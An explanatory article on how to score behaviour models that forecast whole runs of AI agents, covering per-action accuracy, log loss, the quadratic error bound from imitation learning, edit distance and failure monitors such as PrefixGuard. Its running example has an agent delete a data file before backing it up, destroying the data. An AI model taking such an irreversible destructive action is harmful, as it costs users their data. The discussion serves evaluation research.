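# How to score predictions of whole AI agent runs

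## What does it mean to forecast a whole run of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking one action after another and reading the results. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to tools such as a shell, a browser or a calendar and returns the results. A behaviour model is a second program that forecasts what such an agent, called the target agent, will do. It may be a fitted statistical model, another language model, or a learned simulator that imitates both the agent and its surroundings. A run is one complete sequence of observations and actions, from the start of a task to its end. Research papers often call it a trajectory.

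Research on predicting agents' behaviour is older than language-model agents. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveyed methods for predicting another agent's actions, goals and beliefs. The neural network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used an agent's past runs and its current run so far to predict the probabilities of its next action. It also predicted behaviour further ahead, such as whether the agent would consume certain objects.

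A forecast of an agent's next action is easy to score because the agent either takes that action or does not. A forecast of a whole run is harder to score because it can match most of the steps but miss the one that mattered, or predict the right ending but the wrong steps leading to it.

### Who needs such forecasts

The plainest reason to forecast a run is to save money on testing. Every step of a language-model agent requires at least one call to the model, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices collected from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, cost between 715 and 935 dollars for three frontier models, and a pass over the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to 2,270 dollars. A team tuning an agent pays again after every change. Running fewer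 tasks lowers the cost. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a drop from 225 to 47 dollars for one model on SWE-bench Verified at a 20% budget. *EarlyEval* instead stops a run once its outcome looks clear.

A behaviour model can also replace the real run, so that testers do real runs only for the cases where the model predicts a bad outcome. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a learned simulator for agents that park cars, drive and keep a humanoid robot upright. Checking one test case for these agents can take tens of seconds of simulator time, and there are too many possible starting conditions to list.

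Researchers who simulate populations of language-model agents have to pay to run every agent. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, fitted small statistical models to such agents' recorded decisions to see whether these cheaper models could replace the agents.

People who supervise agents need warnings during a run, because a verdict at the end comes too late to prevent anything. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that reads the run so far and estimates the risk of failure. In one of its examples, the monitor gave its first alert at step 13 of a run that failed at step 20.

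### The probability of a run

Suppose someone tells an agent to back up a data file and then delete the original. The agent lists the folder, reads the file, deletes it, runs the backup, checks the result and finishes. Because it deletes the file first, the backup has nothing to copy and the data are lost.

Each action in this run depended on what the agent had done and read before it, and each response depended on the action. For a given task $x$, the probability of a run $\tau$ with $T$ actions is therefore a product:

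$$P(\tau \mid x) = p(o_0 \mid x)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_0$ is the first observation, and $h_t$ is the history before action $a_t$, which consists of the task and all earlier observations and actions. $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the agent chooses $a_t$ given that history, and $E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment then responds with $o_{t+1}$. In the example, the third action contributes the probability of "delete" given the task, the folder listing and the file's contents, times the probability of whatever the shell returns.

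*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses this description, with one more factor for how often each task comes up. It leaves the agent's system prompt and private reasoning out of $h_t$, so it can give agents with quite different harnesses the same external history and compare what each would do next.

A behaviour model replaces $\pi$ with an estimate, $\hat\pi$. If the forecast assumes the real environment, the $E$ factors cancel when we divide the real probability of a run by the forecast probability, so any difference comes from the action probabilities. A learned simulator also has to predict the observations, so a bad forecast from it may come from errors in modelling the environment rather than the agent.

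The same agent produces different runs on the same task because few of the factors in the formula are exactly 0 or 1. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, so one might expect identical runs.

Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task can differ, even at temperature 0. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses, each at two temperature settings, ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Even at temperature 0, the share of tasks solved varied by several percentage points between passes. The software that serves a model rounds and batches its arithmetic differently from one execution to another, and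 tools and timing can add more variation. Lowering the temperature mostly delayed the point at which two runs diverged. For one model, the median moved from token 5 to token 56. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ruled out variation from the environment by using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Repeated runs still differed, and 60% of first differences occurred within the first two tool calls.

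One real run is a single draw from the distribution of runs an agent could produce. A forecast that doesn't match that run may be poor, or it may accurately describe what the agent does in other runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) targets the distribution instead of a single run. Its forecaster, built for reasoning models rather than tool-using agents, reads one run and predicts how likely another run is to reach the same answer. The paper compares this prediction with a figure calculated from ten runs per prompt.

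### The unit scored and the history supplied

Discussions of "step-level" and "run-level" evaluation tend to confuse the choice of what to score, a single step or a whole run, with the choice of what history to give the behaviour model while it forecasts.

With recorded history, the behaviour model predicts each action from the real steps before it. If it predicts "back up" at the third step but the agent chose "delete", the evaluator records the error and gives the model the real deletion before it predicts the fourth action. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. In a rollout, the model's own predictions become the history for later steps. After wrongly predicting "back up", it predicts the remaining actions as if a safe copy existed, so errors can compound.

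The choices are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Recorded history | The behaviour model's own rollout |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for a step** | Did the behaviour model rank "delete" first, given the real listing and reading? | Is the third action of the rollout "delete"? |
| **Score for a run** | How probable was the entire real run, according to the behaviour model? | How close is the generated run to the real one, and does it end with the data gone? |

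People overlook the lower left cell most often. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-likelihood of a run's actions is the sum of the step log-likelihoods:

$$\log \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

If a behaviour model gives probability 0.9 to five of the six real actions in the deletion example and 0.2 to "delete", the whole sequence of actions gets $0.9^5 \times 0.2$, or about 0.12. In natural logarithms, the five easy steps contribute about −0.53 together and the deletion −1.61, for a total of −2.14. This total scores the whole run, but it is computed entirely from recorded history, without the behaviour model generating anything. It is also six times the average score per step, so for this one run the whole-run and per-step scores differ only in scale.

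Step-level and run-level averages can differ when an evaluator pools runs of different lengths. An average over all steps gives a 60-step run ten times the weight of a 6-step run, while an average over runs counts each run once. Fujikawa and colleagues compute both versions from the same step log-likelihoods. The step version measures whether an action is natural in its situation, and the run version measures whether the whole run is natural from its starting point.

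The log-likelihood measures only how probable the behaviour model found the real run. A total of −2.14 corresponds to a probability of about 12%, so the run was somewhat surprising, but we can't tell from the total whether the other 88% went to harmless variants or to runs in which the agent wipes the disk. To find out, we need rollouts, or the full set of probabilities at every step and some way to follow them.

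Some forecasts use both recorded history and the model's own earlier predictions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests language models that predict how an environment with many actors will change. In the board game Diplomacy, the models forecast several steps ahead, either from the true board or from their own predictions. For the prediction market Polymarket, they predicted prices hour by hour from their own earlier price predictions but still received the real trading activity from the log. Even with that help, the fine-tuned models' hour-by-hour rollouts were less accurate than their direct forecasts of the price 24 hours ahead. Calling a forecast "multi-step" therefore doesn't tell readers which parts of the history were real.

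### From the start or from a prefix

Itkin calls a forecast autonomous if it starts from the initial state and generates everything after it, and conditional if it starts after some observed steps, called the observed prefix. A conditional forecast is still a rollout, because it generates everything after the prefix. In teacher forcing, by contrast, the evaluator asks only for the next action, then adds one real step to the prefix before asking again.

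The forecast can take different forms. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) instructs a language model to predict the rest of a web agent's run, through to success or failure, in a few sentences of prose. Huang and colleagues' monitor gives only the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. It warns of imminent failure when the limit is three steps, and gives earlier but vaguer warnings of eventual failure when there is no limit.

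How much a prefix reveals about the outcome depends on the task. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step run in which the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the rest on tests, so anyone who knew the correct fix could have predicted the result around the halfway point. Outcomes seem harder to predict in web research. In an experiment in *Last Step Matters* (2026), one language model read the first half of another's search runs and rated the risk of failure. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.680. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing gives 0.5. The searching agent's own stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.560 at the same point.

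Scores from different starting points are therefore not comparable. In the deletion example, a forecaster that starts after "list, read" has to predict the deletion. If it starts one step later, the deletion is already among the steps it is shown, so predicting the loss of the data takes almost no skill.

Training data can also add a less visible condition to a forecast. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict several future actions at once from a single history, without the observations in between. It uses only successful runs, which suits its aim of improving the agent, but the resulting forecast describes what the agent does when things go well. As a model of the agent's behaviour, it would tend to give too little probability to the runs a safety tester is looking for. Including failed runs in the training data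 would remove that bias.

### When two actions count as the same

To score a predicted action, we first have to decide what counts as the same action. Yagubyan separates the names of the tools an agent calls, the arguments it passes to them, and the text of its final answer. He had six models do 19 office-style tasks ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs agreed at 0.87 on the sequence of tools and at 0.69 on the arguments. Fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word. If a prediction had to match the exact text, both a behaviour model and a second copy of the agent would almost always fail.

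Tool names alone look sufficient for the narrow tools in Yagubyan's study, where consistency in arguments had no significant relation to success. Much of the variation in arguments was minor, such as "Alice" against "alice". Each tool had a specific function, such as creating a calendar event, so its name already carried most of the meaning. Tool names are less informative for coding agents, which often do nearly everything through one general tool, the shell. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same agent that both opened with a shell search, so scoring by tool name would treat their opening actions as identical. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the directory around it and succeeded.

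Runs can also be grouped in other ways. Levy and colleagues treat two runs as equal if their extracted answers match, regardless of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues' system learns a small set of event types that help predict failure, and quite different tool calls can share a type. For questions of harm, the grouping must at least take into account what the action affects, because deleting a scratch file and deleting the only copy of the data are both "delete".

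### The running example

In the deletion example, two actions count as the same if they do the same thing to the same file. Two behaviour models each produce one rollout from the initial state, before the agent has done anything:

| Step | Real run | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list | list | list |
| 2 | read | read | read |
| 3 | delete | back up | read |
| 4 | back up | delete | delete |
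| 5 | verify | verify | back up |
| 6 | finish | finish | verify |
| 7 | | | finish |

Forecast A has the same six actions as the real run but swaps two adjacent ones, so the agent backs up before deleting and the data survive. Forecast B has the agent read the file a second time, which moves every later action down one place. As in the real run, the agent then deletes before backing up, and the data are lost. Forecast A describes a more careful agent, but it gets no credit for that because we are scoring the forecast, not the agent's conduct.

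Someone who compares the columns row by row will probably prefer forecast A, but someone who wants to know whether the file still exists will prefer B.

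## What does per-action accuracy measure, and what does it miss?

Per-action accuracy is the share of steps at which the behaviour model's most likely action is the one the agent took, given the real history up to that step. For a run with $T$ actions it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_a \hat\pi(a \mid h_t) = a_t\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model's first choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Another name for it is top-1 accuracy, since second and third choices earn nothing.

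Log loss uses the same recorded histories, but it depends on the probability that the model gave to the real action:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Lower log loss is better. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. A forecaster only has to rank the most common action first to get the best top-1 accuracy.

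Forecasts A and B in the deletion example were rollouts, so computing these scores requires the two models that produced them. On recorded history, both models predict "list" and "read" correctly. At the third step, model A predicts "back up" and model B predicts a second "read", but the agent deletes the file, so both are wrong. The evaluator then shows both models the real deletion. If both models predict the last three steps correctly, each has a per-action accuracy of five out of six, or 83%, even though model A's own rollout ends with the data intact and model B's ends with the data gone.

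Log loss can separate the two models. Suppose model A gives "delete" a probability of 0.05 at the third step, while model B gives it 0.40, slightly less than the 0.45 it gives "read". If both give 0.9 to each of the other five real actions, model A's log loss is 0.59 and model B's is 0.24.

### Averaging over steps or over runs

As with log-likelihood, evaluators can pool all the steps or average each run's accuracy, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose a model gets 57 of 60 steps right in a long run and 3 of 6 in a short one. Pooling gives 60 out of 66, or 91%. Averaging the two runs' accuracies, 95% and 50%, gives 72.5%.

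Pooling steps from all runs estimates how often the model will be right at a randomly chosen step, which suits someone who cares about the total number of wrong predictions. Averaging accuracy by run is safer when long runs are atypical. An agent that gets stuck may repeat one command forty times, and a model that copies the previous action will predict nearly all of those steps correctly. In a pooled average, a few such runs can hide poor predictions in the other runs.

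Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, evaluated a language model agent that moved through grid mazes drawn in text. They measured its accuracy as the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route, computed within each run and then averaged across runs. They stopped every run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route to filter out cases in which the agent went back and forth between the same squares. We can also read this accuracy as the score of a very simple behaviour model that always forecasts a move along a shortest route.

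### What it is good for

Per-action accuracy is easy to measure because the evaluator needs a log of past runs and one prediction per step, and doesn't have to run the agent or its environment again. Five hundred logged runs of 40 steps each yield 20,000 predictions to check, but these carry less information than 20,000 independent tests would, because the steps of one run share a task and a history.

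Per-action accuracy also shows where errors occur. Arghal and colleagues broke their accuracy figures down by maze size, wall density and distance to the goal. Accuracy fell as mazes grew larger or denser, and it fell steadily with distance up to about 20 steps from the goal. Developers of a behaviour model can use this kind of breakdown to see where the model needs more data, whereas a single score for each run would show only that some forecasts were wrong.

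Recorded history is the right test for a predictor that only predicts one step ahead. For example, a monitor that checks each shell command before the agent executes it always receives the real history, so its earlier mistakes never become part of its input.

Log loss has the same advantages but needs probabilities, which can be awkward to get from models that reason before answering. Arghal and colleagues found that once their agent had written out its reasoning, the probability of its next action token was close to 1, which made it a poor measure of the agent's uncertainty. They instead estimated the agent's action probabilities by counting its choices over repeated runs. An evaluator whose behaviour model is a reasoning model would probably have to sample several predictions at each step, similarly.

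### Routine steps and rare actions

Most steps in a long run are routine. If a behaviour model correctly predicts 49 of 50 steps and misses only the step that deletes a file, its accuracy is 98%. A model that misses only an unnecessary second look at a folder also gets 98%.

Log loss has the same weakness when averaged over many steps. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the 49 routine actions and 0.01 to the deletion, while another gives 0.90 to all 50 actions. The first model's average log loss is 0.102 and the second's is 0.105. Lower is better, so the first model scores slightly better even though it almost ruled out the deletion.

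The maze experiments show how a high average can hide a pattern. In one set of mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. On average, 97.2% of the agent's moves followed a shortest route, so a forecast of shortest routes would score very well. But the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that left the shortest route went towards the key. Those few moves are more useful than the average for judging whether the agent gets distracted.

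Per-action accuracy also misses errors in the probabilities of rare actions. Suppose that after reading the file, the agent backs it up in 90% of runs and deletes it without a backup in 10%. One model assigns exactly those probabilities, and another assigns 99% and 1%. Both rank "back up" first, so both have an accuracy of 90% at this step. In 1,000 runs, the agent will lose the data about 100 times. If we sample 1,000 rollouts from each model, the first model's rollouts will contain about 100 losses and the second's about 10. If we always take the most likely action instead, neither model's rollouts will contain any losses.

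The expected log loss at that step is 0.325 for the accurate model and 0.470 for the overconfident one. Averaged over a 50-step run, this difference of 0.145 is only about 0.003 per step.

### From steps to runs

Recorded history also leaves out situations created by the behaviour model's own predictions. When model B predicts a second "read" in a rollout, its next prediction starts from "list, read, read", which may not occur in the logs. Its accuracy on the logs is no evidence of what it will predict after a sequence they don't contain.

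A simple calculation gives a first idea of how step errors add up. If a model is right at each step with probability $q$, independently of the other steps, it matches a whole run of $T$ steps with probability $q^T$. The predicted run agrees with the real one for at least $k$ steps with probability $q^k$, so the expected number of steps before the first mismatch is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} q^k = \frac{q(1-q^T)}{1-q}$$

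For runs of 50 steps this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Runs matched exactly | Expected steps before the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9.0 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 17.5 |
| 98% | 36.4% | 31.2 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 39.1 |

Real errors aren't independent, partly because they cluster in difficult runs. Suppose each run has 50 steps, and a model predicts every step correctly in half of the runs and 90% of steps in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it matches about 50% of runs exactly, compared with 7.7% if errors were independent. Evaluators can count the runs without a mistake directly in the logs instead of assuming independence. If the model always takes its most likely action and the tools respond as they did before, a rollout follows the real run until the model's first mistake, so it matches these runs exactly.

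We can't tell from the logs what the model would do after that mistake, and independence can fail in either direction. Some errors have no lasting effect, such as the extra "read" in forecast B, which changes nothing in the folder. The model then predicts the same deletion, backup and check that the agent carried out. Other errors change the rest of the run. Once forecast A has a safe copy of the file, all its later actions take place in a different situation from the agent's, even where the action names match.

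At 95% accuracy, a model makes an average of 2.5 wrong predictions in 50 steps if each error affects only its own step. If the first error makes all later predictions wrong as well, the average is 32.5.

### The quadratic bound

The theory of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action at each recorded step. Behaviour models are usually trained the same way, with the target agent as the expert. An imitator acts in the real environment, while a behaviour model only produces a forecast, but both choose each action from a history that includes their own earlier choices.

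Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitator's error rate per step on the expert's own histories, which is one minus per-action accuracy. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\epsilon$$

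The argument has three steps:

- Over $T$ steps of the expert's runs, the imitator makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average, so the probability of at least one mistake is no more than $T\epsilon$.
- Until its first mistake, the imitator does what the expert does and pays the same costs.
- After it, the imitator may be somewhere it has never seen, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, at most $T$ in all.

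Multiplying the largest probability of a mistake by the largest loss gives a bound of $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the bound is 25. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected loss would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.5.

The bound holds for any per-step cost between 0 and 1, so we can also apply it to one minus the cost and get the same limit in the other direction. Forecasts need both limits because underestimating harm is as wrong as overestimating it. The bound assumes that the imitator acts in the same environment as the expert, so it doesn't cover a learned simulator's errors about how tools respond. It is also useless once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1/T$, because a run of $T$ steps can't cost more than $T$. For example, at 95% accuracy over 50 steps, the bound is 125, which is more than the maximum possible cost of 50.

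The worst case can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula describes a sequence with two possible values, in which one slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip makes them right again. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, it gives 9.4 mistakes. That is well below the bound of 25 but almost twenty times the 0.5 mistakes the model makes on recorded history.

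Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for errors the expert can recover from. If a single wrong action, after which the expert takes over, adds at most $u$ to the cost of the run, the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert recovers within a couple of steps, $u$ is about 2 and the bound in our example falls from 25 to 1. But this $\epsilon$ is the error rate on histories that the imitator itself produces, so it can't be measured from logs of the expert's runs. To measure it for a behaviour model, an evaluator would have to give the target agent the model's own rollouts and check at each step whether the agent would have chosen the same action. This is possible with a language-model agent, but it takes an agent call per step, which removes much of the saving.

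Their training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), uses the same idea. It runs the imitator, records what the expert would have done in each situation the imitator reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains again.

### Training on log loss

The quadratic bound was a standard argument against behaviour cloning for more than a decade. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that much of the problem comes from training on right-or-wrong errors, and that training on log loss can keep the bound from growing with run length.

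Their argument starts from the identity in the previous section: the sum of the step log-likelihoods is the log-likelihood of the whole run. A model that minimises log loss over recorded steps is therefore also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution of whole runs. Standard statistical results then limit how far its distribution of runs lies from the true one. If we choose among $|\Pi|$ candidate models using $n$ recorded runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

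$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The number of steps doesn't appear. For an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected total reward of the model's runs then falls short of the agent's by at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $R$ is the range of the total reward of a run. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to $0.14R$, whether a run has 10 steps or 500.

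The proof also gives evaluators a way to bound a behaviour model's error. They sample one action from the model at every step of each recorded run, then calculate the share of runs with at least one mismatch. The expected total reward of the model's rollouts differs from the agent's by at most $R$ times that share. If the outcome is whether the data survive, $R$ is 1. A model that matches the agent throughout 60% of recorded runs can therefore be wrong about the rate of data loss by at most 40 percentage points, provided its rollouts use the real environment. The share of steps predicted correctly gives no such limit unless it is extremely high.

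For agents that behave randomly, this limit is loose. At a step where the agent splits 90 to 10 between two actions, an action sampled from a perfect model will differ from the agent's action 18% of the time. Over ten such steps, even a perfect model will mismatch at least one action in 86% of runs.

The old and new bounds are consistent because they start from different information. Ross and Bagnell take a measured error rate and derive the worst performance it allows, whereas Foster and colleagues use the number of training runs to derive how well a model trained on log loss should perform. Someone who knows only that a model is 99% accurate per step still has only the quadratic guarantee.

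The result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate models must describe the target agent exactly.
- The model must use shared parameters at all steps, as transformers do. With separate parameters for each step, the dependence on length returns.
- The range of total reward must not grow with the length of the run. A yes-or-no outcome satisfies this, but a count of bad actions may not.

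For agents whose choices are partly random, as those of most language-model agents are, Foster and colleagues find that halving the error can take four times as many runs instead of twice as many. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer runs. Length also made little difference in small language-generation experiments, though they describe those results as more nuanced.

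A small log loss per step can add up to a large log loss over a run. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) points this out for language models, whose loss per token is modest but whose loss and KL divergence over a whole sequence generally grow with its length.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that a candidate model matches the agent exactly is the hardest to satisfy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it fails. They constructed cases in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\epsilon^2$ from the truth, but training on log loss selects a model whose squared distance is of order $\epsilon^2 T$, up to the maximum possible value. They also proved that any training objective that adds up losses step by step, not just log loss, can select a model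 that is worse than the best available one by a factor of order $T$. Methods that score whole runs can avoid this in principle, but the one they analyse requires too much computation to use in practice.

Their examples of such mismatches include small models trained to copy large ones and imitators that lack information the expert had. Both are common in behaviour models. A forecaster that saves money is usually smaller than its target, and many forecasters lack access to the agent's system prompt or private reasoning.

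*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated robots that learned to walk from limited observations by copying an expert that could see the full state. The paper's upper limit on the gap between the robots' runs and the expert's is a sum over steps, where each step's contribution depends on how uncertain the hidden state remains. Longer runs therefore allow a larger gap, even with unlimited training data.

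Results are worse for robots and cars, whose actions, such as steering angles, are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error in a rollout can be larger than the error on recorded runs by a factor exponential in $T$. This holds even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves, if the imitator is a smooth function from the current state to an action. The earlier bounds don't help because they require the imitator to match the expert's action exactly with high probability, and a predicted steering angle is almost never exactly right.

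Rounding the angles to a fixed set of values brings the problem closer to the discrete case. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that the rounding error then grows only polynomially with length if the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth enough. Predicting several actions at once also helps in robotics, and this seems to be because the model relies less on the most recent state, which its own errors have affected most. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports similar gains from models that base each decision on an older state but still decide at every step, so the usual explanation, that there are fewer decisions to get wrong, doesn't account for them. The exponential result applies to agents that drive or control robots, but not to ordinary software agents, because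 commands and tool calls are discrete.

A more relevant concern for software agents is that the logs may come from a noisier version of the agent than the one we want to forecast, for example because the developers recorded them at a higher temperature. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that a random action replaces the agent's own with probability $\eta$ at each step. The number of runs needed to recover the clean behaviour from logs alone can then grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps per run. At 5% noise, this factor is about 14 for runs of 50 steps and about 32,000 for runs of 200. If the learner can query the noisy agent for actions in the situations the learner itself reaches, as in DAgger, the number of runs needed grows only with the square of the run length. This difficulty disappears if the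 aim is to forecast the noisy agent itself, because its random actions are then part of the behaviour to predict.

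## How do edit distance and prefix match compare a predicted run with a real one?

A rollout and a real run are lists of actions, often of different lengths, and an evaluator needs to score how similar they are. The strictest measure is exact match, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 otherwise. Forecasts A and B in the deletion example both score 0, as would nearly any forecast of a 50-step run.

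Positional match counts the steps at which both lists have the same action. Forecast A is right at four of six positions, missing only the two it swaps. Forecast B is right at only two because of its extra "read", so A, the forecast in which the data survive, scores higher.

Prefix match counts the steps before the first difference. Both forecasts match the first two steps of the real run, so both score 2, or a third of the run.

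An evaluator can find the matching prefix without generating a rollout if the model always takes its most likely action and the tools respond as they did in the real run. The evaluator has the model predict each action from the recorded history before it, and the prefix ends at the first wrong prediction. Positional match and edit distance also depend on what the model predicts after that error, so they require a rollout.

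### Edit distance

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Forecast B needs one edit, deleting its extra "read".

Trying every possible combination of edits would take far too long, so programs use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from stored answers to smaller problems. Let the predicted run be $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and the real run $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ predicted actions and the first $j$ real ones. Against an empty sequence the distance is just the length, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

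$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{delete } p_i\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insert } r_j\\ D(i-1,j-1)+\mathbf{1}[p_i\neq r_j] & \text{pair } p_i \text{ with } r_j\end{cases}$$

Pairing two actions is free if they match and costs one substitution if they don't. For forecast A, with the predicted actions down the side and the real ones along the top, this gives:

| | (none) | list | read | delete | back up | verify | finish |
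|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(none)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **list** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **read** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **back up** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **delete** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **verify** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **finish** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. Two runs of 60 steps need a table of about 3,700 cells, which takes almost no compute to fill compared with a single call to a language model.

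Damerau-Levenshtein distance, or Damerau distance for short, also counts a swap of two neighbouring actions as one edit. The recurrence for $D(i,j)$ gets a fourth option, $D(i-2,j-2)+1$, when $p_i=r_{j-1}$ and $p_{i-1}=r_j$. In the table, this lowers the cell where the predicted "delete" meets the real "back up" from 2 to 1, and the total distance for forecast A falls to 1.

This recurrence gives the restricted form of the distance, which cannot edit between two actions after swapping them. Suppose the predicted run is "delete, back up" and the real run is "back up, verify, delete". The unrestricted form swaps the two actions and then inserts "verify" between them, for a distance of 2. The restricted form gives 3. Distances from different programs are comparable only if the programs compute the same form.

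### Normalised similarity

One edit is a large error in a run of three steps and a small one in a run of sixty. To put runs of different lengths on one scale, evaluators divide the distance by the length of the longer run and subtract the result from 1:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{D(m,n)}{\max(m,n)}$$

The distance never exceeds the longer length, so the similarity lies between 0 and 1. The two forecasts score as follows:

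| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Positions right | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Matching prefix | 2 | 2 |
| Levenshtein distance (similarity) | 2 (0.67) | 1 (0.86) |
| Damerau distance (similarity) | 1 (0.83) | 1 (0.86) |
| Are the data lost, as in the real run? | No | Yes |

Damerau similarity gives forecasts A and B nearly the same score. Each is one edit away from the real run, and their scores differ only because we divide the edit count by seven for B and by six for A.

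Levenshtein similarity puts B well ahead only because a swap counts as two edits. A forecast that left out "delete" and one that left out "verify" would each be one edit away from the real run and score 0.83, although the data survive only in the first. The two omissions get different scores only if the evaluator weights edits by the harm each action can do.

Similarity also depends on which steps the evaluator includes, and only the predicted steps should count. Suppose a forecaster sees the first 20 steps of a run and predicts the last five, but none of the predicted actions appear in the real last five. The similarity is 0 over those five steps but 0.80 over the whole 25-step run, because the 20 observed steps match automatically.

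### Origins in business-process prediction

Researchers used these measures in forecasting before language-model agents existed. Companies that handle support tickets, loan applications or traffic fines keep logs of the activities in each case, and researchers who study business processes use the logs to predict how an unfinished case will continue. They call the remaining activities the suffix. A case corresponds to an agent's run, and an activity corresponds to an action.

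Polato, Sperduti and colleagues (2016), in *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances*, built a map of the states that a case can pass through and estimated the probability of each move from the data on the case. Their program then searched for the most probable path from the current state to an end. They tested it on almost 4,500 tickets from the help desk of an Italian software company, against a predictor that picked at random among the continuations found in the log. They reported Damerau similarity and a score for the common prefix side by side, for sequences of different lengths:

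| Activities in the sequence | Damerau similarity | Common prefix | Random predictor: Damerau similarity | Random predictor: common prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
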